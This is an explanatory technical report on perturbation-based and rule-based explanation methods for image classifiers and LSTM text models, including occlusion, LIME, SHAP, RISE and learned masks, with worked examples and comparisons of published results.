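# Explaining image classifiers and recurrent text models by perturbing inputs and extracting rules

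## What does it mean to explain a network by changing its input?

Post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's output without changing the model. Neural networks need it most clearly, because a network has a very large number of numerical weights, set by training on labelled examples, and reading them gives almost no idea why it labelled one photograph "dog" or one restaurant review "negative". Some explanation methods look inside the network. Others work from outside, either by changing part of the input (a perturbation) and recording how the output changes, or by stating an if-then rule under which the output holds.

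Researchers developed most of these outside methods between 2014 and 2021 on convolutional networks, which classify images, and recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. Transformers, an architecture that came from language processing, have since taken over most vision tasks, according to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), though *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) reports that convolutional models remain in clinical use. In language, transformers are the standard architecture, according to Merrill, Li and colleagues in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026). Recurrent layers have returned in hybrid models such as Qwen 3.5, in a newer form that allows parallel training.

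### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a typical early network. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. Guerzhoy's lecture slides describe a first-layer neuron as this weighted sum of the pixels in its patch. The network then moves the filter two pixels and repeats the sum with the same weights, so an edge or a blob of colour produces much the same response wherever it is in the picture.

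Each filter yields a map of how strongly each place in the image matches it, and the first layer produces 96 such maps of 55 by 55 values. The network sets negative values to zero and then keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps and makes small shifts of the object matter less. Four more layers each apply filters to the previous layer's maps. The resulting 9,216 numbers go into ordinary layers, where every input can affect every output, and these layers produce one raw score per class. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

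Zeiler and Fergus trained this network on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a public collection. Nobody chose what the filters should respond to. The researchers found that filters in the second layer responded to corners and simple colour edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects. These findings describe the network in general, but they don't show which part of a particular photograph produced its label.

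### Reading word by word

A recurrent network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. It takes in these lists one after another and keeps a single running summary of what it has processed so far. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that relying on this one summary makes connections between distant words hard to capture. Training is also difficult because the correction signal tends to fade as it travels back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, uses gates to reduce that fading, and *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) recounts that it became the dominant approach in early neural language modelling.

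Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, set out the equations for an LSTM that classifies documents. At word number $t$ the network has three things in hand: the embedding $x_t$ of the current word, an output state $h_{t-1}$ left over from the previous word, and a memory $c_{t-1}$, the cell. From $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ it computes a list of candidate values $\tilde{c}_t$, each between −1 and 1, and three gates, which are lists of values between 0 and 1. Then it updates the cell, entry by entry:

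$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory the network keeps, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate it adds. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the new memory appears in the output state, $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry and tanh maps each value to between −1 and 1. Both $c$ and $h$ start at zero. After the last word, the network multiplies the final output state by a weight matrix and applies a softmax to get class probabilities.

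Suppose, for example, that one entry of the cell is 0.6, and the next word gives a forget gate of 0.5, an input gate of 0.9 and a candidate value of −1. The new value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.6, so a single word has reversed the entry's sign. If the forget gate had been 1 and the input gate 0, the entry would have stayed at 0.6.

The gates depend on $h_{t-1}$, and therefore on all the earlier words. The same word can thus have a large effect in one sentence and none in another, and removing a word changes the gate values at every later step. Inspecting the cell directly doesn't help much either. Murdoch and Szlam used an LSTM with 512 entries in its state for Yelp reviews that averaged 160 words. They cite earlier work that found a few cell entries with a readable meaning, such as whether the text is inside quotation marks, but most entries are hard to interpret this way.

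### Queries, scores and two senses of "rule"

An explanation method is model-agnostic if it only needs to submit inputs and read outputs. It works the same way on a convolutional classifier, an LSTM, and a commercial system behind a web interface. It doesn't need access to weights or gradients (a gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input value changes by a tiny amount). However, it takes computing time, since every altered input requires a new run of the network. It can also show only how the output depends on the input, not how the network computes the steps in between.

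The usual product is an attribution, a score for each part of the input that says how much it contributed to one output. Some methods return a short list of the important parts instead, and some describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods, for all their differences of vocabulary, rest on the same idea of taking parts of the input away. They reduced each method to three choices:

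- how it removes a part of the input;
- which behaviour of the model it watches, for instance the probability of one class or the size of the error;
- how it condenses the many possible comparisons into a score or a selection.

Most of the disputes about these methods concern the first choice or the third.

This literature uses the word "rule" for two unrelated things. The first is an if-then rule that a person can read and apply by hand. Murdoch and Szlam extracted phrases from their LSTM and built a classifier from such rules: if a review contains "worst customer service ever", return "negative"; if not, try the next phrase on the ranked list. The anchors method produces the same kind of rule for single predictions. The second is a propagation rule, a formula for passing an output score backwards through a network's layers to produce an attribution. *Learning Important Features Through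 Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, whose "Linear rule" divides a change in one neuron's output among the neurons that feed it. This rule has no condition to check against a sentence or a photograph, and it requires the network's internals, so it is not model-agnostic.

### Covering one patch at a time

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus used it to test whether their classifier was identifying the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings, such as grass behind a dog. They recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct class for the intact image, then covered one part of the image with a grey square and recorded the new probability. They moved the square and repeated this until they had covered every part of the image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features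 in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square as scanning from left to right and top to bottom with a fixed step. The changes in probability, plotted by position, form a heat map.

Write $f(x)$ for the class score of image $x$, and $x_{-i}$ for the same image with something else put in place of patch $i$. The attribution of the patch is the fall in the score:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

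In an invented example, a classifier gives the intact image a probability of 0.90 for "dog". If covering the face lowers this to 0.15, the face receives a score of 0.75. If covering a strip of grass lowers it only to 0.88, the grass receives 0.02. A patch can also receive a negative score. If covering a ball next to the dog raises the probability to 0.95, the ball receives −0.05, because it was drawing probability towards another class.

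One of the published images contained such a pair. The network's most probable label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a third image, which showed several objects, the strongest map responded to faces, while the output was sensitive to the dog. These last two cases are a good argument for measuring at the output, because the strongest response inside the network did not show which part of the image most affected the classification. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model locates objects, because the correct class loses much of its probability when the object is covered. That seems right for the three images they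 show, but three images are too few to show how often the classifier relies on background across the other classes.

Occlusion takes little computation compared with other perturbation methods. Dividing a 224-by-224 image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 patches, so the method needs one run on the intact image and one for each covered patch, or 197 in total. Trying every combination of covered and uncovered patches would take $2^{196}$ runs, a number with 60 digits.

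*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows from the formula that if a part of the input never affects the function, its occlusion score is zero. However, a part with a score of zero may still be relevant.

### Two dog faces

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and a classifier's score for "dog" is 1 if at least one dog's face is visible and 0 otherwise. The middle column of this table gives its scores. The right-hand column gives the scores of a different classifier that requires both faces, as a detector for "pair of dogs" might.

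| Faces visible | Score if either face is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Left only | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion produces a blank heat map for the first classifier. Covering the left face leaves the right one visible, so the score stays at 1 and the left face receives 1 − 1 = 0. The right face receives 0 by the same calculation, as does every patch of grass. Yet the two faces are the only things in the picture that the classifier responds to, and covering both at once would lower the score to 0.

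Each of these zeros means only that the score does not fall when that patch alone is removed. The network may still have used the patch. A larger square would reveal this if the dogs sat side by side, since it could cover both, but not if they stood at opposite ends of the frame.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated the same situation with a tiny network whose output rises with the sum of its two inputs and then levels off at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output. Gradients don't help either, because they are zero where the output is flat. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) turned the idea into a test for explanation methods. The test uses optimisation to generate two image features, either of which alone produces the same output as the pair. A sound method should give them equal credit. Occlusion would meet that requirement, but it would give both features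 zero credit.

The opposite procedure starts with the whole image covered and uncovers one patch at a time. This gives each face 1, for a total of 2, even though the score can rise by only 1. For the second classifier in the table, the results are reversed, so covering gives each face 1 and uncovering gives each face 0. Covert and colleagues attribute this problem to both procedures making only one comparison per part, which ignores how the parts interact. LIME and related methods address this by covering many patches at once in many different combinations.

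Redundant evidence is common enough to matter in practice. Dogs, for example, have two eyes and two ears. Murdoch and Szlam extracted the phrase "horrible horrible horrible" as a sign of a negative Yelp review, and deleting any one of the three words would probably not change the prediction.

### Nothing can simply be left out

Covering part of an image is not strictly the same as removing it, although this report has used the words interchangeably so far. The image network described above needs all of its roughly 150,000 input numbers to run, and it has no input value that means "unknown". It processes a grey pixel like any other. In the formal account by Covert and colleagues, explanation by removal requires a function that accepts any subset of the input's parts and gives a result that does not depend on the missing ones. A trained classifier is normally not such a function, so the person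 explaining it has to construct one, usually by choosing a replacement for the missing parts, such as grey, black, a blurred copy or plausible generated content. Each choice gives a different function, and so possibly a different explanation of the same network on the same image. Another group was filling the square with random pixels instead of grey as early as 2014, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

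Training a separate network for every subset of the input's parts would avoid having to replace the removed parts. But this would take far too much computation for images, and the predictions would come from networks other than the one being explained.

An LSTM accepts sentences of any length, so one can delete a word and close the gap. But the network then processes a different sentence, which may be ungrammatical or have the opposite meaning. Deleting "not" from "not worth the money", for example, turns a negative judgment of value into a positive one. One can instead put a placeholder word in the empty position, but this is again a replacement.

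A replacement may also produce an out-of-distribution input, which is one unlike those the model was trained on and for which its output may be arbitrary. Photographs seldom contain a flat grey square in front of a dog, so training puts little constraint on how a network responds to one. In a demonstration on the blog of MathWorks, the company that makes the MATLAB software, a network returned the label "notebook" when a grey square of 71 by 71 pixels covered part of a photograph. According to the blog, the square perhaps looks like a notebook to the network, and the region beneath it must be important. These are separate explanations, since the network could have responded to the square itself or to the loss of what it covered. The class score falls by the same amount either way, so this one query is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

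## How do LIME, SHAP, RISE and learned masks find the image regions that matter?

Occlusion hides one patch at a time, so if an image shows two dogs and either face is enough for the label, it rates neither face as important. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE instead hide many regions at once, in hundreds or thousands of combinations, and use the results to calculate one importance value per region. Optimised-mask methods search for one small part of the image that determines the score.

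LIME, SHAP and RISE share some notation. For an image divided into $d$ regions, a mask $z$ is a list of $d$ entries, where $z_j = 1$ means that region $j$ is visible and $z_j = 0$ means that it contains the replacement. The class score of the resulting image is $f(z)$. There are $2^d$ possible masks, and the three methods differ in which ones they evaluate and how they combine the scores.

### Fitting a linear model to masked copies

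*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"). A simple formula may imitate a network near one input even if the network is too complicated for such a formula to describe everywhere. LIME fits a formula of this kind, called a surrogate model. For images, it is a weighted sum with one coefficient per superpixel, a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels that the program switches on or off as a unit.

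Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the public code does by default:

1. A segmentation algorithm called quickshift divides the image into superpixels. It treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups points that lie close together. Photographs from a standard test set came out at about 60 superpixels each.
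2. The program flips a fair coin for every superpixel to decide whether it stays visible, and fills the hidden ones with their own mean colour. It makes 1,000 masked copies this way.
3. The network processes each copy, and the program records the score $y_i$ of the class in question.
4. Each copy receives a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. A linear regression fits the scores to the masks.

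The weight in step 4 depends only on the fraction $t$ of superpixels that are hidden:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The kernel width $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and its default is 0.25. A copy with a tenth of its superpixels hidden then has a weight of 0.98, a copy with half of them hidden has 0.50, and a copy with nine tenths hidden has 0.02. The regression in step 5 chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

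$$\sum_{\text{copies } i} \pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{d}\beta_j^2$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant term and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if copy $i$ shows superpixel $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The first part is the weighted squared error of the imitation. The second is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and has a default strength of $\lambda = 1$. With 1,000 copies and fewer than 100 superpixels it makes little difference, so Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their theory. A coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much the score rises when superpixel $j$ becomes visible. The user normally sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

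The 2016 paper describes a slightly different procedure. Ribeiro and colleagues also chose the number of visible superpixels at random, so some copies were almost intact and others almost empty. Before fitting the final weights, they selected ten superpixels with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took them around ten minutes.

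LIME's default version is only loosely "local". If each of 60 superpixels has a one-half chance of being hidden, nearly every copy hides between 18 and 42 of them, and the copies' weights fall from about 0.8 to 0.2 as more are hidden. Because almost none of the copies are close to the original photograph, the surrogate mostly describes how the network responds to half-hidden images.

A weighted sum also can't express cooperation or redundancy between regions. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe a photograph, divided into 11 segments, that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important segments coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first segment visible, the probability was 77%. Uncovering the second raised it to 81%, an increase of 4 percentage points rather than the 30 that its coefficient might suggest. The coefficient is valid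 as an average over many masks, but it is a poor guide to the difference between these two.

Ribeiro and colleagues mention a different limit. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the masked copies and reporting the result to the user, which would at least show when a linear model fits badly.

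### Dividing the score fairly

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies game theory to the same problem. Its method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Here the participants are the parts of the input, and the proceeds are the difference between the score of the intact input and the score with every part missing.

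Start with all regions hidden and uncover them one at a time in a random order. When region $i$ appears, note how much the score changes. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the average of this change over all possible orders. Written as a sum over the sets $S$ of regions that may already be visible, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

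where $F$ is the set of all regions. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. In the photograph with two dogs, whichever face appears first raises the score from 0 to 1. Each face comes first in half the orders, so each receives 1/2 and the grass receives 0. Covering one patch had given both faces 0, and uncovering one patch had given them 1 each.

Lundberg and Lee justify this formula by showing that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions plus the score of the empty image equal the score of the intact image. Missingness means that a part absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that a region's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They infer that LIME,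 whose weights are chosen heuristically, must violate local accuracy or consistency.

This argument for the Shapley value settles only how to divide the scores $f(S)$ once they have been computed. The scores themselves depend on what replaces the hidden regions, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out for KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values. Also, someone who only wants to know which regions matter most may not care whether the numbers add up.

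KernelSHAP uses the fact that Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted linear regression like LIME's. The regression has no penalty, and a mask with $|z|$ visible regions has the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

For four regions, this gives a weight of 1/4 to each mask with one or three visible regions and 1/8 to each mask with two. The weight is infinite when the image is fully hidden or fully visible, so the fitted model must match the network exactly in both cases. Programs can build these two conditions into the regression, or replace infinity with a large constant such as a million, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes.

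These weights are high for masks that show almost none or almost all of the regions. With 60 regions, the 60 masks that show a single region have a combined weight of 1, while the more than $10^{17}$ masks that show exactly 30 have a combined weight of 0.07. An almost empty image counts as much as an almost intact one, though it looks little like the photograph. LIME's kernel gives high weight only to the almost intact ones. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that different weightings of the same linear fit produce different known ways of dividing a payoff, so the choice of kernel determines what the scores mean.

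Exact Shapley values for 60 regions would take $2^{60}$ runs of the network, or about $10^{18}$. KernelSHAP estimates the values by running the network on a sample of the masks, which introduces some error.

### Averaging over soft masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, did without both the regression and the superpixels. They defined the importance of a pixel $u$ as the average class score over all random masks that leave it visible:

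$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\,\big|\,M(u)=1\big]$$

Here $x \odot M$ is the image multiplied by the mask pixel by pixel, so hidden pixels become zero. RISE estimates this average by running the network on $N$ masked copies of the image, multiplying each mask by the score it produced, adding up the results, and dividing by $N$ times the average mask value.

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, RISE starts each mask as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each set to 1 or 0 with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 with interpolation, so that light areas fade into dark ones, and cuts out a 224 by 224 window at a random position. Because this shifts the cells slightly each time, the final map varies smoothly from pixel to pixel. Switching pixels on and off independently would create fine patterns that can make networks respond erratically, and would require far more masks. Petsiuk and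 colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

One of their photographs showed several sheep, and ResNet50 also predicted a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

Petsiuk and colleagues also compared the methods by deleting pixels from ImageNet photographs in order of importance. A good ranking should make the class probability fall quickly. Averaged over the whole deletion, the probability for ResNet50 was 0.108 with RISE's ranking, 0.122 with LIME's and 0.142 with a sliding occlusion window. However, RISE used 8,000 masks and LIME 1,000, so the difference between them could be due to the number of masks as much as to the method. RISE maps can also be noisy, with small spots of the background marked as important, which they attribute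 partly to the limited number of masks.

### Four regions, four answers

Suppose an image has four regions: a bird's head, its body, its tail and a patch of sky. The class score is 1 if the head, body and tail are all visible and 0 otherwise, and random masks show each region with probability 1/2. To keep the arithmetic simple, RISE's masks here have hard edges that follow the regions, a simplification Covert and colleagues also make when they compare RISE with other methods.

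| Method | Head | Body | Tail | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear fit, all masks weighted equally | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| RISE | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Occlusion gives the head an importance of 1 because hiding it alone lowers the score from 1 to 0. This value applies only when everything else is visible. The values for the three parts add up to 3, although the score can't change by more than 1.

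The linear fit uses 16 masks, 8 of which show the head. The score is 1 for two of those eight, one with the sky and one without, so their average score is 1/4. The average is 0 when the head is hidden. The head's coefficient is the difference between the two averages, 1/4. The sky's coefficient is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0. The constant term is −1/4, so the surrogate predicts −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2 for the intact image, whose true score is 1. Lundberg and Lee object to this violation of local accuracy.

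A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is uncovered, taken over all possible orders of uncovering the regions. Here the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the last of the three bird parts appears. Each part is the last of the three in a third of the orders, so its value is 1/3. Uncovering the sky never changes the score, so its value is 0, and the four values add up to 1.

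RISE reports the average score when a region is visible, without subtracting anything, so only differences within a RISE map are informative. The head gets 1/4. The sky gets 1/8, because one of the eight masks that show the sky also shows the whole bird. The average over all 16 masks is also 1/8, so the sky has no effect, even though its value is half the head's.

A region's coefficient in the unweighted linear fit is twice the difference between its RISE score and the overall average, which gives 2 × (1/4 − 1/8) = 1/4 for the head and 2 × (1/8 − 1/8) = 0 for the sky. This holds for any classifier when each region is visible with probability 1/2, since Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same expression for LIME with a very wide kernel. The two methods therefore rank the regions identically, apart from sampling error.

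Changing LIME's kernel width moves its coefficients between the values in two rows of the table. With all 16 masks and no ridge penalty, the head's coefficient is 0.25 for a very wide kernel, 0.45 for the default width of 0.25, and 0.91 for a width of 0.1. The sky's coefficient stays within 0.03 of zero at every width. As the width shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach those of occlusion, because only the intact image and the copies with one hidden region still affect the fit. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) similarly reported that replacing LIME's kernel with the Shapley kernel significantly changed how the fit divided non-linear effects among the features.

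With a narrow kernel and 60 superpixels, very few random copies have appreciable weight, so the fit depends on those few. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients stabilize once there are enough copies, but the number they show to be sufficient grows with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default width. They acknowledge that the bound is poor for narrow kernels, and it is useless for choosing how many copies to make.

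### Searching for a single mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a mask instead of sampling masks at random. Their deletion game hides as little of the image as possible while lowering the class score as much as possible. Their preservation game keeps as little of the image as possible while the score stays high. The mask $m$ now holds a value between 0 and 1 for every position, and intermediate values partially blur the image.

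The obvious way to play the deletion game is to minimise the score plus a penalty on the hidden area. This worked badly. In one photograph the mask developed structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, where the object was a pole, it added sharp patterns to the sky and left the pole alone. Both masks lowered the score by exploiting quirks of the network without hiding the relevant object. Fong and Vedaldi therefore minimised a longer expression:

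$$\lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau),m))\big]$$

The first term penalizes the hidden area. The middle term penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, which discourages fine patterns. The last term is the probability of class $c$ for the masked image, where $\Phi$ stands for the blurring, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ so that the mask can't depend on exact pixel positions. The mask is a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values that the program enlarges and blurs. The GoogLeNet experiments used 300 steps of gradient descent with $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and $\beta = 3$.

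Unlike LIME and RISE, learned masks require access to the network's internals, because every step needs the gradient of the score with respect to the mask. The paper nevertheless describes the method as model-agnostic.

A learned mask describes an edit to the image, so anyone can check it by making another edit. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training images for this class seemed to show more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Fong and Vedaldi also compared eyes and feet in 3,558 animal photographs from 76 classes. In every class, their masks marked the eyes as more important on average.

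The weakness of learned masks is that they depend on how area is weighted against score. In the bird example, suppose the preservation game subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ for each region kept, and each region must be either visible or hidden. Keeping the head, body and tail then gives $1 - 3\lambda$, and keeping nothing gives 0. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the best mask shows the whole bird, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it shows nothing. Nothing about the classifier indicates which $\lambda$ is right. In the deletion game, hiding any one of the three parts is enough, so the mask will cover one of them more or less arbitrarily, and the other two will look irrelevant.

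Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the exchange rate by fixing the area in advance. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the image, they look for the smooth mask of exactly that size which gives the highest score:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{\|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|,\; m\in\mathcal{M}} \Phi(m\otimes x)$$

In this formula, $\Phi$ is the network's score, $m \otimes x$ is the image blurred outside the mask, $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of smooth masks. They repeat the search for areas between 5% and 80% of the image and report the smallest area that reaches a preset score, by default the score of the intact image. If the regions in the bird example are equally large, the smallest area is three quarters of the image, whatever the settings.

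To hold the area fixed, the program sorts all mask values from smallest to largest and compares them with an ideal list of zeros followed by the right number of ones. A heavy penalty on the difference forces the mask towards the target area and makes its values close to 0 or 1. This penalty also has a weight $\lambda$, but its exact value has little effect on the mask as long as it is large.

Such a mask is guaranteed to be the smallest smooth mask that suffices only if the search found the best mask of each size, and 1,600 steps of gradient descent on a deep network can't ensure that.

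In the area sweep, the score never fell as the mask grew towards its final size for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, so evidence mostly accumulates. But in a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole. A common location test checks whether the map's highest point lies on the object. With VGG16 on the PASCAL VOC photographs, Fong and colleagues' method scored 88.0%, RISE scored 86.9%, and always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.6%. The gap between the two methods is small, and a map can pass the test by marking the object even when the network relied on something else.

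### Models simple enough to solve

Nobody knows the right explanation for a deep network, but we can work it out for a very simple model. Garreau and Mardaoui studied what LIME returns for two such models when the number of masked copies is large.

Their shape detector gives 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image contains the shape and hidden superpixels turn black. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME assigns 1 to that superpixel and 0 to all others, as it should. If the shape spans $p$ superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about $1/2^{p-1}$ and the rest get about 0. The bird example is the case $p = 3$. Five runs of the default program on a handwritten digit agreed closely with the exact version of the formula.

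The division does not depend on how much of the shape each superpixel holds. If a few pixels of the shape cross a boundary, the main superpixel's coefficient falls from 1 to about a half, and the superpixel containing those few pixels gets the same coefficient. Finer segmentations make the problem worse. For a shape spread over ten superpixels, each coefficient is about 1/512 with a wide kernel, and only one random mask in 1,024 shows the whole shape. More than a third of runs with 1,000 copies would contain no such mask. In those runs, the fit would return zero everywhere, even though the detector depends on all ten superpixels.

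The other model is linear, a sum of pixel values $x_u$ multiplied by fixed weights $w_u$. If $r_u$ is the replacement value of pixel $u$, the coefficient of superpixel $J_j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u\in J_j} w_u\,(x_u - r_u)$$

at any kernel width. In their test the weights were largest in the lower right corner of the image. That corner was already black, as was the replacement, so its coefficient came out as zero. The default mean-colour replacement has an odder consequence. If a linear model gives the same weight to every pixel in a superpixel, filling it with its own mean leaves the sum unchanged, and LIME assigns it nothing however large the weight.

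This result connects LIME to integrated gradients, a method from 2017 that uses the network's internals. To avoid relying on a single gradient, which may be zero at the original image, it averages the gradient along a straight path of images from the original $x$ to the replacement image $r$, and multiplies it by the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_u = (x_u - r_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big((1-\alpha)x+\alpha r\big)}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha$$

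In the two-input network from the previous section, whose output levels off at 1, occlusion and the plain gradient gave both inputs a score of zero. Integrated gradients gives each input 1/2, because the gradient is 0 along the first half of the path from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and 1 along the second half.

If a network is smooth, the averaged gradient gives a tolerable linear approximation to it between the original image and the replacement. LIME's coefficient for a superpixel should then be close to the sum of the integrated gradients inside it, according to the formula for linear models. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on 1,000 images per network by comparing the top five superpixels of both methods. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on small images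 and 0.71 for a 12-layer network. On full-size photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, where random choice would give 0.05. An index of 0.35 means that two or three of the five superpixels agreed.

The similarity is nearly exact for simple models but partial for the deep networks that people want to explain. Where it holds, 20 gradient evaluations replace 1,000 runs. It fails completely for models made of decision trees, because their gradient is zero everywhere.

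### How much the settings matter

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), Schallner, Rabold and colleagues trained a network to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells, then used LIME with different segmentation algorithms to explain 85 correct detections. They compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as relevant, again using the Jaccard index.

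| Segmentation | Overlap with marked area |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 |

The network and images were the same in every row, so the results are good evidence that the segmentation can change what a user sees. They are weaker evidence that compact watershed gives truer explanations, because Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm except the default version of quickshift to maximise this overlap. A superpixel that fits a parasite neatly will score well even if the network also used the surroundings. The researchers expect other algorithms to do better on large, uneven features.

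Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, took the methods apart and recombined the pieces. They varied the segmentation, the masks, the number of masks and the final formula separately, on 1,000 ImageNet images and three convolutional networks. To score an explanation, they hid the pixels step by step, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and subtracted the average class probability of the second run from that of the first. Higher is better. These are their averages, in percentage points, for masks over 49 segments:

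| Masks | Number of masks | RISE formula | Linear fit | SHAP-weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, half hidden | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| Random, half hidden | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Random, half hidden | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 400 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 |
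| One segment hidden at a time | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

With thousands of random masks, the RISE formula and the linear fit score almost the same, as the arithmetic of the bird example suggests. With 50 masks, the linear fit does much worse. It has 50 unknowns, one for each segment plus the constant, and only 50 observations, so it probably overfits. The RISE formula, which uses averaging, declines less, and with 50 masks it still beats one-at-a-time occlusion for practically the same amount of computation.

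More surprisingly, random half-hidden masks did better than the sampling in the fourth and fifth rows even for the SHAP-weighted fit. KernelSHAP's theory gives most weight to nearly full and nearly empty images, and that sampling runs those first, as KernelSHAP does by default. One possible reason the half-hidden masks did better is that the test also measures the network on partly hidden images. Pihlgren and Främling's weighted regression differs slightly from the one that yields Shapley values, so the comparison isn't direct evidence against KernelSHAP.

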